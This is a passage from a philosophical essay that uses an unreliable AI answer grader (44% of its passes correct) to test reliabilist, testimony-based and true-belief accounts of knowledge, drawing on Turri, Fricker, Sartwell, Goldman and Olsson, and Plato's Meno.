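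Turri suggests that it can be reasonable to rely on someone who usually fails. If there are 100 possible diagnoses, and one doctor is right 30% of the time while no other reaches 15%, patients should trust the first doctor. Turri therefore proposes *ecumenical reliabilism*, which requires knowledge to come from a trustworthy ability but doesn't require that ability to be right most of the time. The doctor is trustworthy because no available alternative is better. By that standard, the grader isn't trustworthy on whether this model's answers are correct, because someone who believed that every answer it passed was *wrong* would be right 56% of the time.

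The case is less clear if the user doesn't know the figure. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, gives the example of Cyril, whose wife Maud sometimes comes home late, usually from work but occasionally from seeing her lover. She always tells him she was working, and he has good evidence of her past honesty and no reason for suspicion. Fricker thinks that when Maud is telling the truth, Cyril knows she was at work, although she could easily have lied and he would have believed her.

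A user might test the grader on a strong model and find that 97% of its passes are right. Someone might then replace the strong model with the weak one without telling the user, who believes a pass that happens to be correct. This user might be in Cyril's position. If Cyril knows where Maud was, perhaps the user knows that the answer is correct.

The comparison gives only limited support to the view that unreliable methods can produce knowledge. By "reliable", Fricker means that a person couldn't easily have formed a similar false belief by the same method, which is close to the safety condition. In her main example, Maud usually tells the truth, so believing her is reliable in the sense that Turri says knowledge doesn't require. In another version, which is more like the 44% grader, Maud is nearly always with her lover and tells the truth only this once. Fricker thinks that Cyril still knows,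 but admits that this version is easier to dispute. She still proposes a form of reliabilism, based on a list of approved methods and similar to Goldman's later account of justification.

Fricker adds that if Cyril found out about the affair, he could no longer know from Maud's word alone that she had been at work. Similarly, a user who learned the 44% figure would lose any knowledge that the pass had given them. A user who never tested the grader would keep any such knowledge, but would also believe the 240 incorrect answers that pass, with no way to tell them from the 190 correct ones.

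### Whose ability is it?

For a belief to be knowledge, abilism requires it to manifest the believer's own ability, and the ability discussed so far is the grader's. The user has only read the word "pass" and believed it, much as a spectator who correctly predicts that Williams will get a hit plays no part in hitting the ball.

One solution is to treat the grader as part of the user's own method of finding things out. Fricker accepts this for some devices. A short-sighted person who always wears glasses sees *with* them, and someone who always carried an effective lie detector might similarly judge statements with it. She is less convinced that other people can be part of someone's method. A grader that a user has chosen, set up and tested is more like the glasses than like another person, but an unreliable grader doesn't improve the user's method much.

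Fricker also imagines someone who believes everything they hear, but has a guardian angel who steps in whenever a statement is false. That person would never form a false belief, but their method would be poor and would fail as soon as the angel left. The example grader would do the angel's job badly. If a user would otherwise accept every answer from the weak model, the grader would stop them from believing 560 of the 800 incorrect answers, but not the other 240.

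Users may themselves be able to judge when a grader deserves trust. Someone who tests graders on different kinds of questions, and believes only the passes that the tests support, can take some credit for being right, unlike someone who picked the cheapest grader and believes every pass. A user with this ability would normally reject the 44% passes, so their true beliefs would come from other verdicts.

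### If true belief is enough

Crispin Sartwell goes further than Turri and argues that any true belief is knowledge. On that view, the user knows that each of the 190 passing answers that are correct is correct, whether or not the grader detected this. A true belief based on a coin toss would also be knowledge.

Sartwell's view avoids the arguments about luck and reliability, but it makes the amount of knowledge a grader gives a poor reason for choosing that grader. A user who believes the passes of the program that passes everything would gain 200 pieces of knowledge about the weak model's answers, ten more than from the example grader, but also 800 false beliefs instead of 240. To explain why the example grader is better, Sartwell would have to count the false beliefs as well, and their number depends on how well the grader separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

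### What knowledge adds to a correct verdict

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way, which raises the question of why people value knowledge more. The same puzzle arises when an unreliable grader correctly passes an answer. If a doctor follows correct advice, the patient benefits equally whether the doctor knew it was correct or trusted a bad grader.

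Socrates answers that true beliefs tend to run away unless we tie them down by working out the reason for them. If a user believes the answer to the remainder question is 25 only because a grader passed it, they may change their mind when another grader fails it. A user who has done the arithmetic has a reason to keep the belief and can show where the other grader went wrong.

Reliability doesn't tie a belief down in this way, since a user can rely on an excellent grader without understanding any of the answers. It also can't make a correct verdict more correct, just as a good cup of coffee tastes no better because it came from a reliable machine. Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson reply that reliability is valuable partly because someone who got a true belief from a reliable process is likely to get more of them. If a user keeps grading the weak model, the next passing verdict has an 87% chance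 of being right with the strict grader and a 44% chance with the example grader.

Turri's comparison with achievements suggests a different kind of value. People admire a hit more than a lucky bounce, even if both win the game, and they may value a true belief more when ability produced it. That gives mathematicians a reason to find a proof themselves. It matters less to a doctor who needs correct advice, whoever gets the credit. But the doctor still has a practical reason to want more than a true belief, because before treating the patient they can't tell whether the advice is one of the 190 correct passes or one of the 240 mistakes.
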